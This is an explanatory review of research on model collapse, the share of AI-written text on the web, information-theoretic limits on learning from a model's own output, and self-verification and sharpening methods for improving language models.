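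According to King's College London's announcement of the study, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), one outside data point is enough to prevent collapse "in all cases". In the 2025 version of the paper, however, the outcome depends on the model and the source of the outside data. Another remedy in that version is to build a prior expectation about the parameters into the fitting. This prevents collapse in the coin-like models, but with the Poisson distribution and one common choice of prior, the average still falls to zero unless outside data are added. King's College London reports that the published version finds similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and that the team has yet to test larger networks. Jangjoo and colleagues point out that large networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes.

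An older theoretical result points the other way. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) analyses loops in which the model samples at a low temperature. It proves that, for almost any starting point, a single output eventually takes over the whole dataset, and it extends the analysis to loops that receive a limited amount of outside data each round. The results probably differ because a low temperature biases the model in the same direction every round. Random drift from a million examples is tiny, so one outside example can counteract it, but a consistent bias does not shrink as the sample grows. The one-example result therefore seems to depend on unbiased sampling, which developers often don't use.

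In practice, models also train on each other's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. Some sources are stable, such as natural data or a model that is no longer updated. Wu and colleagues count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. They prove that the pattern of arrows determines which models collapse. A model whose data traces back to stable sources does not collapse over any number of training rounds, even if it never sees natural data directly and learns only from another model that has not collapsed.

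A connection to a good source isn't enough to prevent collapse, though. In one of their examples, a model learns from a stable source and from a second model that trains only on its own output. The second model gets worse without limit, and this makes the first model worse too. The theorems cover linear regression with finite samples, and a broader class of standard statistical methods when the samples are very large. Like the work on exponential families, they don't extend to language models.

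Collapse is irreversible in a closed loop, where no outside data comes in to restore what the models have lost. In the models that Jangjoo and colleagues study, however, a small amount of outside data is enough to reverse it. Together with the results above, this makes it hard to defend broader claims, such as the one in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that collapse is generally irreversible and recovery nearly impossible.

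### Do deployed models show signs of collapse?

The web is the obvious place for such a loop to form, because developers collect training text from it and people publish AI-written text on it. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector for the Pew Research Center on 490,000 English-language pages. They took the pages from January 2021 to July 2026 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that an AI model had written or substantially edited them. Among pages from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third.

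The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages before ChatGPT existed, and presumably most of those were false alarms. False alarms at that rate are far too few to explain the rise to 9.35% by the first half of 2026. The figure of over a third is less reliable because, as Pew Research Center explains in its methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random selection.

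AI-written text is also unevenly spread. In the first half of 2026 the detector flagged 4.6% of .org pages and only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, so a developer who favours university and government sources will collect much less of it. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes and words such as "delve" and "tapestry" were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in early 2023. This is evidence that the web's prose is becoming more uniform, which makes the training data less varied, but it doesn't show that any model has deteriorated from training on it.

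The web resembles the accumulating loop much more than the replacing one. The old pages are still there, and most of a current snapshot shows no sign of AI. People also add new facts to what they publish and discard much of what a model gives them, which acts as a crude filter. The worst laboratory results come from training with no human text left and no selection, and those conditions don't currently exist on the open web. A smaller, lasting penalty of the kind Dohmatob and colleagues describe may well be possible there, since a 10% share of AI text is not negligible and models have systematic habits.

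If that penalty were large, it would probably show up in pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Companies used to keep these figures private, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%. Anthropic's curve, published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan,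 2026), also falls over time.

While AI-written text was spreading across the web, the base models of two leading developers got better at predicting text, and OpenAI's improved at an increasing pace. This is strong evidence against the most dramatic form of collapse.

But falling loss does not isolate the effect of synthetic data. Over the same years developers also changed their computing power, training methods and data selection, so loss might have fallen faster without model-written text, or more slowly. An average can also hide what happens to rare cases. A model that improves a little on common code and gets worse at an obscure programming language may well have a lower loss overall. Schaeffer and colleagues, who dismiss most of the catastrophic predictions, regard the loss of rare cases as a real danger for this reason. And as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on the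 later stage of reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own attempts, so the curves cannot be used to tell whether that stage narrows what a model can do.

To isolate the effect of synthetic text, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in how much of it is in their training data, and test them on both rare and common material. Gerstgrasser, Dohmatob and their colleagues made similar controlled comparisons, but they used children's stories and models of at most about 200 million parameters.

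## Can a model gain new information from its own output?

The usual argument that a model can't learn anything from its own output relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory.

### The data processing inequality

The theorem is about mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The uncertainty about an unknown quantity X, its entropy, is

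H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

This is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 2 bits for a choice among four equally likely options. The mutual information between X and Y is the average drop in that uncertainty when someone learns Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

It is zero if X and Y are unrelated, and equals H(X) if Y settles X completely.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin out of sight, and a witness reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the flip. A second person hears only the witness and repeats the report correctly 90% of the time. The repeated report is right 82% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits. Even a perfect repetition would carry only 0.53 bits, because the second person knows about the flip only through the witness.

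The same holds for training. Let X be some part of the world, D the training data and Z the trained model. If training uses nothing but D and some randomness unrelated to X, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

Li and colleagues give a compact proof. One can split the information that D and Z together carry about X in two ways:

I(X;D) + I(X;Z | D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D | Z)

The second term on the left is zero, because someone who already has the data learns nothing more about X from a model built from that data. The last term can't be negative. So I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;D), and any difference between them is information about X in the data that the model didn't capture.

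Suppose a coin with an unknown bias comes up heads 62 times in 100 flips. The best estimate of its bias is 62%, with a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100), or about five percentage points. If a computer then simulates a million flips of a coin with a 62% chance of heads, the simulated share of heads will almost certainly be within 0.2 points of 62%. Anyone who mistook these for real flips would report a standard error of 0.05 points, a hundred times too small. The uncertainty about the real coin is still about five points, because the simulation repeats any error in the original estimate.

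Synthetic data improved estimates in one chemistry experiment, probably without breaking this limit. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, trained generative models on short computer simulations of a fluctuating energy gap in a molecular system. With synthetic data added, 0.1 nanoseconds of simulation gave estimates about as accurate as 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of direct simulation. The likely reason is that the standard calculation misses some of the information in a short simulation, and a well-chosen model recovers part of it. A count of heads already uses all the information in a set of coin flips, so synthetic flips add nothing. In the chemistry experiment, synthetic data reduced the error only up to a point, and the remaining error depended on the training data and the model.

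### Closed and open loops

In a closed loop, each model trains only on what the previous one wrote, so the inequality applies again in every round:

I(X; next model) ≤ I(X; current model)

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue that sampling and training errors keep a model that imitates its own output from copying itself exactly, but that nothing in the training objective makes the resulting change an improvement.

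Li and colleagues saw such a loop fail while training a judge, a model that decides whether responses meet requirements such as being concise or using the requested format. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation. The team then trained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. Its acceptance rate fell in every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses it was judging stayed the same. Each critique looked reasonable when read alone, so nothing within the loop revealed the drift.

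They describe this as exactly what the inequality predicts, which is a little too strong. The inequality rules out a gain in information, but the judge could still stay the same or become more lenient. For the judge to become steadily stricter, there must also be a bias in that direction each round, as there is with low-temperature sampling. They report the case only briefly, as an observation from ongoing work, and give no acceptance rates.

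The loop opens when an external signal S takes part in training. The bound then becomes

I(X; next model) ≤ I(X; current model) + I(X; S | current model)

The added term is the information S carries about X beyond what the model already has. For the coin, S might be another hundred real flips, or a letter in which the mint states that it makes only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 50% of the time and one that lands heads 60% of the time. With that letter and 62 heads in 100 flips, the odds would be about 17 to 1 in favour of the 60% coin. A second copy of the letter would add nothing, because the bound includes only information that is new to the model.

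A verifier's verdicts are also a signal of this kind. Random sampling supplies a variety of attempts, and the verifier picks out the good ones. Both are needed, because the randomness is unrelated to X and a verifier has nothing to select if every attempt is the same. A pass-or-fail verdict can carry at most one bit, and only if both outcomes were equally likely does it carry that much. The average is at most about 0.08 bits per verdict if 1% of attempts pass, and about 0.01 if 99.9% pass. Checking is therefore least informative on problems that a model almost always fails or almost always solves.

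The bound gives only a maximum. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is mainly qualitative and can't predict how many examples a given project would need.

A loop can be open without involving people. As Zenil and colleagues point out, a system that reads instruments, runs experiments and submits its conjectures to independent checks could constantly receive outside information with little human help. A loop in which people run every step is still closed if the model provides the training text, the targets and the evaluations.

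### Higher scores without new information

A model's test scores can rise even when it trains on its own output with almost no outside input. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, had small pretrained models write about 5 million tokens of text without a prompt, then fine-tuned them on it. They removed passages that overlapped with the test questions but did not check the text for quality or truth. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, improved in reasoning, mathematics and code. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary public text did not reproduce the gains in mathematics and code, so those gains can't have come simply from further training.

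The gains lasted on two multiple-choice tests, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the largest gain was an early spike that faded towards the starting level. To benefit from such a spike, a developer has to know when to stop, which requires a test with known answers and therefore an external signal. The same procedure did not improve LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model from another family, at mathematics and made it substantially worse at code.

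Alemohammad and colleagues hypothesize that the training brings out abilities the model already has, which would explain why the benefit depends so much on the model. They found that text from Qwen3-8B, a larger and more capable model with a different training recipe, helped the small Qwen model less than text the small model had written itself. They have not measured this mechanism directly.

In a further experiment with the Pythia family of models, this kind of training cut the models' ability to recite held-out passages word for word by more than 95%, while their benchmark scores held steady or rose. This apparent loss of information about specific texts, without a loss in performance, is compatible with the data processing inequality, which limits how much information a model contains but not how well it uses that information. Sharpening, in which a model makes its own better answers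 more probable, also relies on better use of information the model already has.

### Information that takes work to extract

The main objection to the closed-loop argument is that mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code.

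The 2020 theory therefore counts only what a limited observer can use. It fixes a set of prediction methods that the observer is able to run and defines

usable information = (lowest average loss without the message) − (lowest average loss with it)

where both losses are the best that any method in the set can achieve. Decrypting the messages raises this figure from almost nothing to a large amount, even though decryption adds no mutual information. Usable information therefore breaks the data processing inequality.

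A calculation can be much harder in one direction than in the other. *Information, Processes and Games* (Abramsky, 2016) gives the example of 3 × 5 = 15, which is a multiplication when read from left to right and a prime factorization when read from right to left. Multiplying two very large primes is still quick, but recovering them from their product may take more computing power than anyone has. In terms of mutual information, however, the product already contains all the information needed to determine both primes.

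Philosophers face the same puzzle in logic, where Jaakko Hintikka called it the "scandal of deduction". If the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion, no proof should provide new information, and mathematicians would have nothing to discover. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, describe Hintikka's answer, which separates two kinds of information. Deduction never increases depth information, but it can increase surface information, which someone can compute. On this view, the data processing inequality concerns something like depth information, while a model answering questions needs surface information. D'Agostino and Floridi object that Hintikka's answer covers only some kinds of logic, and they argue that even simple propositional reasoning can be informative.

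Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply this idea to training data. They consider an observer with a limited computing budget who wants the shortest description of some data X. The description consists of a program P that predicts the data and the extra bits needed to correct its predictions:

minimise (length of P) + (expected value of log 1/P(X))

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure this observer can learn. The second part is what still looks random to the observer. A rough estimate of epiplexity uses nearly the same sum over the training run as Donoway and colleagues' excess description length.

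Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells that are either on or off, and a short rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The team trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps. Since the starting row determines the final one exactly, the final row contains no additional information in Shannon's sense. The models nevertheless learned very different amounts from three rules that are equally simple to write down:

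| Rule | What happened in training | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict the result | Little |
| 30 | The model made no progress, as if the result were random | Almost none |
| 54 | The model kept improving as it received more computation | A great deal |

So computation can create something for a model to learn, but it doesn't always. Rule 30 used as much computation as rule 54 and produced only noise.

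A model trained on a program's output may also have to learn more than the program contains. In another of their experiments, a program picked a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols would come next, given the current one. It used the table to generate a long sequence, then hid part of the table. A model trained on the results learned to work out the hidden probabilities from the sequence, something the program never had to do. Similarly, a mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but the reader has to work out the murderer from the clues.

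Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn in data, whether or not that structure is true or useful for a given task. A description of an invented world with elaborate, consistent rules could have high epiplexity and contain nothing correct about the real one.

### AlphaZero

The best-known example of learning through computation is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), it started with random parameters, the rules of the game and no human games at all. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore possible continuations and arrives at its own move probabilities, π. When the game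 ends, the rules give the actual result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term trains the network to predict results, and the second trains it to pick at once the moves that the search took time to find. The next games use the improved network, which makes the next searches better too.

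AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from judging positions better. Some of what it learned may have been new to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions that illustrated those concepts (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

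AlphaZero's loop is open by Li and colleagues' definition, because the rules score every game independently of the network. But the rules of chess fit on a few pages, while the trained network takes up megabytes. Someone with the rules and unlimited computing power could work out the best move in every position without playing any practice games. Nearly everything else in the network therefore came from working out what the rules imply. Finzi and colleagues conclude that, for any observer with limited computing power, a description of AlphaZero's algorithm differs from the result of running it for thousands of processor hours.

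### Can self-generated data widen a model's features?

Zhang and Du (2025), in *Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics*, argue that self-generated data has another limit. A neural network turns each input x into a list of numbers, its features Φ(x), and bases its predictions on combinations of them. Zhang and Du argue that the features of anything the model writes lie in the space that Φ already spans. Training on such text could change the weight of existing features or combine them differently, but it could never add a new direction. On their account, self-generated data would improve fluency and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) but not capability.

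The argument assumes that all the training examples come from the model itself, that the architecture stays the same, and that learning proceeds smoothly, without sudden reorganisations. The wider theory also assumes that the importance of successive features falls off according to a power law. Most importantly, the proof keeps Φ fixed, but in a real network Φ depends on the parameters and so changes during training.

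The argument depends almost entirely on this last assumption. Zhang and Du define the space as everything spanned by the features of all possible inputs, including text by people. A new page of human writing therefore lies inside it, and the same reasoning would show that a model can't learn new features from human text either. Features clearly changed in AlphaZero, whose network began with random features and learned useful ones from its own games, although it had the rules to score those games. The argument is more plausible for a short, light round of fine-tuning that barely changes the features, and LLaMA-3.2-1B's failure to improve in mathematics is at least consistent with it.

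### Contingent facts and derivable consequences

The data processing inequality and the objection to it are both correct, but they apply to different kinds of knowledge. The inequality strictly limits what a model can teach itself about contingent facts, which are facts that could have been otherwise, such as the bias of a particular coin, a hoopoe's wingspan or last night's temperature in Leiden. If neither the training data nor an external signal contains any information about such a fact, the model can't learn it by generating more text and can only guess.

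A model can learn by working out the consequences of what it already has. The rules of chess determine whether a position is a forced win, so given the rules, there is no uncertainty in Shannon's sense about the answer, even before anyone works it out. The data processing inequality therefore places no useful limit on what a model can learn by finding the answer. The same is true of theorems, which is why AI systems can find new proofs without new observations.

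In games against itself, AlphaZero discovered and often played each of the twelve openings most common among human players. It could find them because the rules of chess make them good moves. But its games contained no information about how popular those openings are among people, because the rules don't determine that.

A model can derive new information by combining facts from its training data. If one page gives a bird's weight and another its wing area, the model can divide one by the other and get a figure that nobody has published, though the result is only as accurate as the two measurements. Large models are trained on an enormous number of such facts, so there is probably a great deal left for them to derive.

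What a model can derive in practice also depends on how much computation it can use. The molecular simulations that Huang and colleagues used are calculations from a physical model, but they take so much computing time that the team looked for a way to run fewer of them. When a calculation would take too long, people have to measure the answer instead, even if it follows in principle from what they already know.

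A long derivation is also easy to get wrong. If each step is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is free of errors only about 37% of the time. A model that trains on its own derivations without checking them will therefore learn many false conclusions along with the true ones.

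## How far can a model improve by judging its own answers?

A model can filter out some of its wrong answers by checking its own work. Developers can then train it on the answers it accepts, without an answer key or human graders. This helps only if the model is better at recognising a right answer than at producing one, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as

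gap = (accuracy of the answers the model keeps) − (accuracy of all its answers)

If 40% of a model's answers are right, and 55% of the answers it keeps are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. Training the model to reproduce the kept answers faithfully should raise its accuracy to about 55%. If the model keeps answers at random, the gap is zero, however many answers it writes.

### Facts, calculations and taste

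Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap by what the model has to check:

- A factual gap is the difference between recall and recognition. A model may fail to name a country's capital but confirm it when someone proposes it. Naming the city means producing the right tokens one after another from the whole vocabulary, while confirming it takes only a "true" or "false".
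- A computational gap exists where finding an answer takes more work than checking it, as with a sudoku.
- An aesthetic gap is the ability to tell good writing from bad without being able to write well. Models sometimes prefer a stronger model's text to their own, but nobody can measure objectively whether the preference is right.

A model can't improve by judging its own answers if it can't check them, even when the check is easy. Song and colleagues gave 4×4 sudokus to Qwen-2 models of four sizes. The three smaller models, with up to 7 billion parameters, gained almost nothing from judging their own solutions. The largest, with 72 billion, solved 9% of the puzzles, but 26% of the solutions it kept after judging them were correct. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining text contains plenty of checked mathematics but very few checked sudokus. The smallest models had no useful gain on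 mathematics problems either. With the more reliable ways of asking for a verdict, the share of errors removed by selecting answers grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse this kind of training under the name of sharpening. Its simplest version has four steps:

1. Sample N answers to each question from the model.
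2. Score every answer with the model itself, for example by the probability it gives to the whole answer.
3. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each question.
4. Fine-tune the model on the answers kept.

Training a model on the answers it judges best can't add information about the world, because of the data processing inequality. It does save computation, since the trained model can immediately give an answer that used to take N samples to find.

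A model can miss its own most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins with "The" 60% of the time and then has ten equally likely continuations. The other 40% of the time it begins with "Since", after which one continuation has a probability of 90%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, starts with "The" and produces an answer with a probability of 6%, while the most likely answer starting with "Since" has a probability of 36%. It is easy to compute the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers is intractable in general. Ten random samples would include the 36% answer about 99% of the time.

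Sampling can't find an answer that never comes up, so sharpening needs what Huang and colleagues call coverage:

coverage coefficient = average over questions of 1 ÷ (probability of the model's top answer)

The coefficient is 20 if the top answer has a probability of 5% on every question, and a million if that probability is one in a million. At 5%, a few dozen samples per question will usually include the top answer. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs samples in proportion to the coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can avoid this in theory, but only for families of models with enough mathematical structure.

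Coverage concerns the answer the model rates highest, which may be wrong. Sharpening improves accuracy only if high ratings and correct answers go together.

An early test covered seven models, including GPT-3.5 and several small open ones, on six tasks in mathematics, logic and college science. For each question, the team sampled 50 answers from a model and kept the one that the model rated most probable. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Greedy decoding was harder to beat. Every model improved on it in at least one task, but in some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples rose. Some models were so weak at the task that their probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were correct. In other cases, the most probable answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

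The team then fine-tuned models on the selected answers for four of the most promising combinations. Accuracy rose by 2% to 19% relative to greedy decoding. These figures slightly overstate the gains, because they come from the best point in each training run.

### Recognition comes before recall

To see how a factual gap arises, Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 150 facts that no model had been trained on before. Other models invented the facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine, politics and religion. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training data stated each fact in ten differently worded sentences. The eight models came from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), with one model of 3 to 4 billion parameters and one of 11 to 14 billion from each.

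After every pass through the sentences, the team asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to judge proposed cures, some right and some wrong. The training data contained no such questions. Guessing scores 50% on the judging task.

All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. For a while, a model could judge proposed answers well above chance but name almost none of the correct ones itself. More training usually closed this gap, sooner in the larger models, but it never closed in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer can't tell from it whether a model can recognise the facts or state them yet.

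Recognition also lasted longer. After the models were trained on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while recognition declined gradually and then levelled off. However, after training on sentences that replaced the old answer with a new one, the models stated the new answer but accepted both as correct. Such a model would let outdated facts through if it filtered its own text.

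Davidson and colleagues conclude that recognition and recall need different amounts of exposure, which gives three regimes:

| Exposure to the fact | Recognises it | States it | Possible gain from self-judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | No | No | None |
| Intermediate | Yes | Rarely | Some, if the right answer comes up among the samples |
| Ample | Yes | Yes | Little, because the model already gives the right answer |

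The last column is an inference, since they did not test selection among a model's own samples.

They looked for the same regimes in commercial models from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families. Outsiders can't control what those models train on, so the team chose facts that differ widely in how much people write about them: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. To make the false versions, they moved the index by up to 2%, changed the scores by up to 10 points and altered two of the lottery numbers.

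The regimes appeared in the same order. For the most thinly covered events, mostly old ones, the models could neither give the figure nor tell a true one from a false one. As coverage increased, they became able to recognize true figures before they could reliably state them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. The models did both well for recent share prices, but did not fully reach that stage for lottery numbers from any year. Longer reasoning barely changed how many facts the models could state, as one would expect, because nobody can derive these facts.

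The tests of commercial models are less conclusive than the controlled ones, because nobody outside the companies knows how often each event appears in the training data. Lottery numbers may also be harder to memorise than share prices for reasons unrelated to coverage. Comparisons of the same kind of fact across different years avoid that problem and show the same pattern.

The case for a ceiling on self-improvement rests on facts the model has seen too rarely. A model that has never seen the Hoibalbali fact might guess the name by luck, but nothing in its parameters would lead it to keep that guess and discard the others.

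### Can filtering improve a model's facts?

Song and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2024 after testing Qwen-2 models on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions collection. The three larger models answered between 14% and 41% correctly, but judging their own answers improved their accuracy by less than one percentage point. The team argued that answering a question and judging the answer both depend on whether the model has learned the fact, so checking adds almost nothing.

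Davidson and colleagues reply that these facts had probably passed through the intermediate regime, so the models could recall them as well as recognize them. That can't be true of most of the questions, since even the best model got 59% of them wrong. A mixture of well-known and unknown facts, with few in between, would fit the numbers better.

The two experiments also measure different things, because Davidson and colleagues showed the model the right answer, while Song's models could choose only among answers they had written themselves. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this difference matters. They asked three open models about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right. On 9%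 of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Such facts are present in the parameters, but sampling does not produce them, so coverage fails. Letting the classifier choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy by 12% relative to greedy decoding. Accuracy could have risen a further 40% if the right answers had been among the samples. The team trained the classifier on answers labelled as right or wrong, so this was not purely self-judgement. The classifier ranked answers more accurately than the models' own true-or-false verdicts did.

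The measurements therefore don't really conflict. A model can recognise facts that it can't state, which contradicts Song and colleagues' explanation. But they are still right that a model gains very little on factual questions by filtering its answers with its own judgments.

### Why the gains level off

Models can improve at mathematics by judging their own answers, but the gains soon stop. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters repeatedly answer GSM8K problems, judge their answers and train on the results. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the largest model as in the smallest. In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved more than selection could explain, because they also learned to put their answers in the format that the test required.

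The models' answers also became less varied. The team measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. The models got better at problems they could already solve fairly often, but lost the ability to solve some that they had solved only occasionally, probably because they failed to recognise rare correct answers and so trained on common wrong ones.

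Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with a pair of equations. They measure the model's uncertainty (the average negative log-probability) about a typical answer and about the answer it selects as best. The difference between the two is the gap, and they assume that it drives both figures down. The gap after t rounds is then

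G∞ + (G₀ − G∞) × exp(−ct)

where G₀ is the starting gap, G∞ is a part that may never close, and c is the speed of learning. The total fall in the uncertainty of a typical answer is

α ÷ (α − β) × (G₀ − G∞)

where α and β are the rates at which answering and judging improve. If answering improves twice as fast as judging, the total gain is twice the part of the gap that closes, since the judge moves ahead while the solver catches up. A larger starting gap leads to a better end point. If each round closes half of what remains, three rounds deliver seven-eighths of the gain.

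This curve closely fitted the results of ten rounds of training. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, went from 73% to 89% on GSM8K and from 30% to 45% on MATH, a harder set of problems. These scores are on the questions used in training, so they may overstate the gain on new ones. Sun and colleagues also compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter model at different stages of development. The version that had already been through reinforcement learning improved far more slowly than the one that had only basic training, which suggests that self-judging helps a finished model less.

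The equations fit the data but are not derived from how networks learn. They also track uncertainty rather than accuracy, and a model can become more certain of wrong answers.

### When agreement replaces correctness

Majority voting shows how that happens. The model answers each problem several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that agree with the most common answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), each round of training, if run to completion, multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. With β at 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, whether or not it is right. In practice, each update makes only part of this change.

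He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model like this on a large set of mathematics problems. At first it matched and sometimes beat a model trained with the answer key, but then its accuracy fell while its answers kept converging. Adjusting the settings only postponed the decline, which began after about 1,000 training steps in the most stable version. In a related experiment, they rewarded the model's confidence on one problem at a time. In 22 of 25 cases, training strengthened the model's initial answer, whether right or wrong. Training on a problem where the favoured answer was mostly wrong could still correct the model's answers to other problems.

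Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while those with 512 or more went wrong. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this by the parameters that all problems share. Suppose one of them makes the model slightly more inclined to answer "0" to anything. With N problems, whatever is specific to one problem receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared inclination receives a contribution from all of them. More problems therefore mean that each answer settles more slowly, which gives the shared inclination longer to grow. In Ding's simplified model, the answers collapse into one when the number of problems exceeds roughly

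ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ² × G)

Here δ is the size of the chance imbalance at the start, λ is the strength of the shared influence, and G is larger when the model is less confident in its initial answers. Doubling λ cuts the safe number of problems to about a quarter. Above the threshold, the model gives the same answer to every problem, and its answers agree perfectly with one another.

Ding tested the mechanism in a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. Removing the shared influence prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The formula was much less successful at predicting which individual runs would fail, so developers can't yet use it to determine how many problems are safe.

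### Training the judge

If weak judgement limits self-improvement, training the judgement itself might raise the limit. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, took three Qwen2.5 models and trained one copy of each to solve mathematics problems and another only to say whether its own solutions were correct. The second copy received no reward for solving anything, but its answers improved as well. Averaged over six tests, the results were about equal:

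| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The copies trained to judge also wrote shorter solutions, with about a quarter as many tokens at 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model detecting when a solution is probably wrong, which avoids much pointless rechecking. Judging a solution also involves working through the problem, so the training may have served as practice in solving.

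They report that training to solve does not, in turn, improve judgement. Their figures support this only for the smaller models. When the models judged another model's solutions, training to solve raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.4 points and lowered that of the 3-billion model by 4.6. The 7-billion model gained 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 it gained from training to judge.

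Both kinds of training used an answer key to decide which solutions were correct, so every step of the loop depended on information from outside the model.

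## What happens when the checker makes mistakes?

A checker that makes mistakes can still improve a model, as long as it passes right answers more often than wrong ones. How much the model improves depends on what kind of mistakes the checker makes.

### Filtering a thousand answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 arithmetic problems and gets 5% of them right. A checker passes 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. It keeps 40 of the 50 right answers and 190 of the 950 wrong ones, so about 17% of the answers it keeps are right. That is more than three times the original share, but most of the new training set is still wrong.

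If the student reproduces the kept answers faithfully, developers can repeat the process with the student as the new generator. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × (pass rate of right answers ÷ pass rate of wrong answers)

Here the factor is 4, and the share of right answers goes from 5% to 17%, 46%, 77% and 93% over four rounds.

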